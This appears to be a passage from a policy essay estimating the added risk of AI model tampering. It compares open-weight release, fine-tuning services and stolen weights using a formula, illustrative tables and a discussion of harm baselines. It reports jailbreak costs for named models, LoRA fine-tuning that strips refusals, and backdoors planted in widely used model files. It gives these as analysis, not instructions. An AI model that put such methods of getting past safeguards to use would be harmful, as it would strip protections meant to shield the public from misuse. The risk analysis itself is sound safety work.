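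H₀ depends on the attacker's best alternative. In July 2026, an attacker who needed only the abilities of Grok 4.5 could jailbreak it for under $300, so the resistance of Fable 5 mattered less. This also cost less than altering the largest open model, where one LoRA run cost about $1,000. But altering the open model cost less than jailbreaking Fable 5. Spending $14,000 failed to produce a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The same money would have paid for the LoRA run and more than 200 hours on the 16 chips needed to run the altered model, though that model might have been less capable than Fable 5.

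The harm terms are the hardest to estimate. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biosecurity tests of AI models are from estimates of real-world risk. A test score isn't a direct estimate of H₁, so the values below are invented.

### Three routes compared

Suppose one developer releases an open model slightly better than the altered models already in circulation. Suppose also that another company lets customers fine-tune a leading closed model, and that a state-backed group may steal it. That group can already do far more harm than an ordinary criminal, so both of its harm values are higher. The N of 1 for theft is an average, which could represent ten groups that each have a one-in-ten chance of getting the weights.

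| Illustrative input | Open release | Fine-tuning service | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers with access (N) | 10,000 | 500 | 1 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Harm possible after tampering (H₁) | 11 | 12 | 150 |
| Harm possible by other means (H₀) | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of not being stopped (s) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Added risk** | **8,100** | **60** | **36** |

The open release adds the most by a wide margin because so many people can use it, even though each gains only one unit. The fine-tuning service adds little because of the provider's checks. The thief gains 50 units, but theft still adds far less than the open release because there is only one thief.

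Raising the two probabilities does little to move the fine-tuning service or the theft up the ranking, because neither probability can exceed 1. If every check at the service failed and every attacker succeeded, the service's added risk would rise from 60 to 1,000, still far below 8,100. The number of attackers and the gain in harm have no such upper limit, and small changes in H₀ can reverse the order.

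| Change | Open release | Fine-tuning service | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,100 | 60 | 36 |
| All checks at the service fail | 8,100 | 1,000 | 36 |
| An equally good open model is already available | 0 | 30 | 36 |
| The thief has already published the stolen model | 0 | 0 | 16,200 |

In the third row, criminals can already do 11 units of harm with the other open model, so the new release adds nothing and the service adds half as much as before. The state's alternatives hardly change, so theft moves from last place to first. In the fourth row, 10,000 people get a model that lets each do 12 units of harm, up from 10. The chances of success and of not being stopped are both 0.9, as for an open release, so the total is 10,000 × 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 16,200.

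Better safeguards on closed models can make open releases matter more. If criminals could do 10 units of harm only because they could jailbreak a weakly guarded chatbot, their H₀ might fall to 6 once its provider fixed the weakness. The open release would then add 5 units per attacker instead of 1, raising its total to 40,500. The world would be no more dangerous, because criminals would have lost one source of help and the open release would simply make up more of the help they had left.

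### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one year, but a private copy works for as long as someone keeps the file. If biologists discovered in 2028 that a seemingly harmless question led to a new danger, providers could block that question on their own services, but every private copy would still answer it.

It also fits hidden changes to served copies badly, because the attacker's own abilities don't grow. The harm depends on how many people use the altered model and how long they trust it. One person who planted a backdoor in a popular file could affect thousands of companies. A better calculation would multiply the number of users by the chance that the backdoor goes unnoticed and by the harm to each user, then subtract the harm the attacker could have done with ordinary malware.

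An average also hides how the gain is distributed. An average gain of one unit across 10,000 attackers might mean that everyone can run slightly better scams, or that 9,999 people gain nothing and one gains 10,000 units because he lacked only the help the model gave him. The second case is far worse if that person can cause an epidemic, which is much harder for a society to absorb than more fraud. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

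The inputs are probably related, too, because a skilled attacker is both more likely to succeed at tampering and harder to stop. If half of all attackers had a 90% chance of succeeding and a 90% chance of not being stopped, and the other half had a 10% chance of each, both averages would be 50%. The formula would then put the chance of succeeding and not being stopped at 25%. The true figure would be 41%, the average of 81% and 1%, nearly all of it from the skilled half. For rare attackers who could cause extreme harm, a separate calculation is safer than including them in an average.

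### Is the harm already available?

The main objection to worrying about tampering is that H₀ is already high. Textbooks and scientific papers contain a lot of dangerous information, criminals have tools that work without AI, and altered open models already answer most requests. So a new release changes little, and restricting it would deprive honest users of the model for almost no gain in safety. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI used a version of this reasoning when it compared an altered version of the model with other open models. Anthropic's jailbreak scale starts from the same point, measuring capability gain by whether a jailbreak offers anything beyond public tools or sources.

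The objection is strong for common requests. A fraudster who wants a convincing email has many adequate sources, and a slightly better source won't change his results much. The objection also applies to much of hacking, where open models have trailed closed ones by only months.

The argument that people could get the same help elsewhere is weaker for long technical projects, as it is with filtered training data. UK AISI found that AI systems were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory work. SecureBio reports that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its filters off scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6% for experts. Library books don't provide that kind of help, and weaker models provide less of it.

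Those scores don't prove that a novice could build a weapon with such a model. Turner's caution about test scores applies here too, and the novice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what stops would-be attackers today. A capable model without refusals adds a great deal if they mostly lack good advice, but less if they mostly lack laboratory skill or access to materials. A trial that gave novices such a model and watched them attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty would do more to settle the question than another written test.

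A second reply is that measuring each release against whatever is already public can miss the combined effect of several releases. If two companies are about to release equally capable open models in the same week, each can correctly say that its own release adds nothing, because the other's will be available anyway. If both held back, the 8,100 units in the example would not occur. This baseline therefore suits a developer deciding alone, but a government that can set rules for both companies should measure the two releases together, against a world with neither.

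That argument works only if someone can influence both companies. A US developer has no say over a Chinese competitor, so holding back may achieve little beyond losing customers. The baseline for closed models is easier to change. FAR.AI published its results with a proposed minimum standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the standard as built entirely from defences that developers already run in their products. If the developers of the most easily jailbroken models adopted it, attackers would lose a low-effort alternative to tampering, although the altered open models already in circulation would remain.
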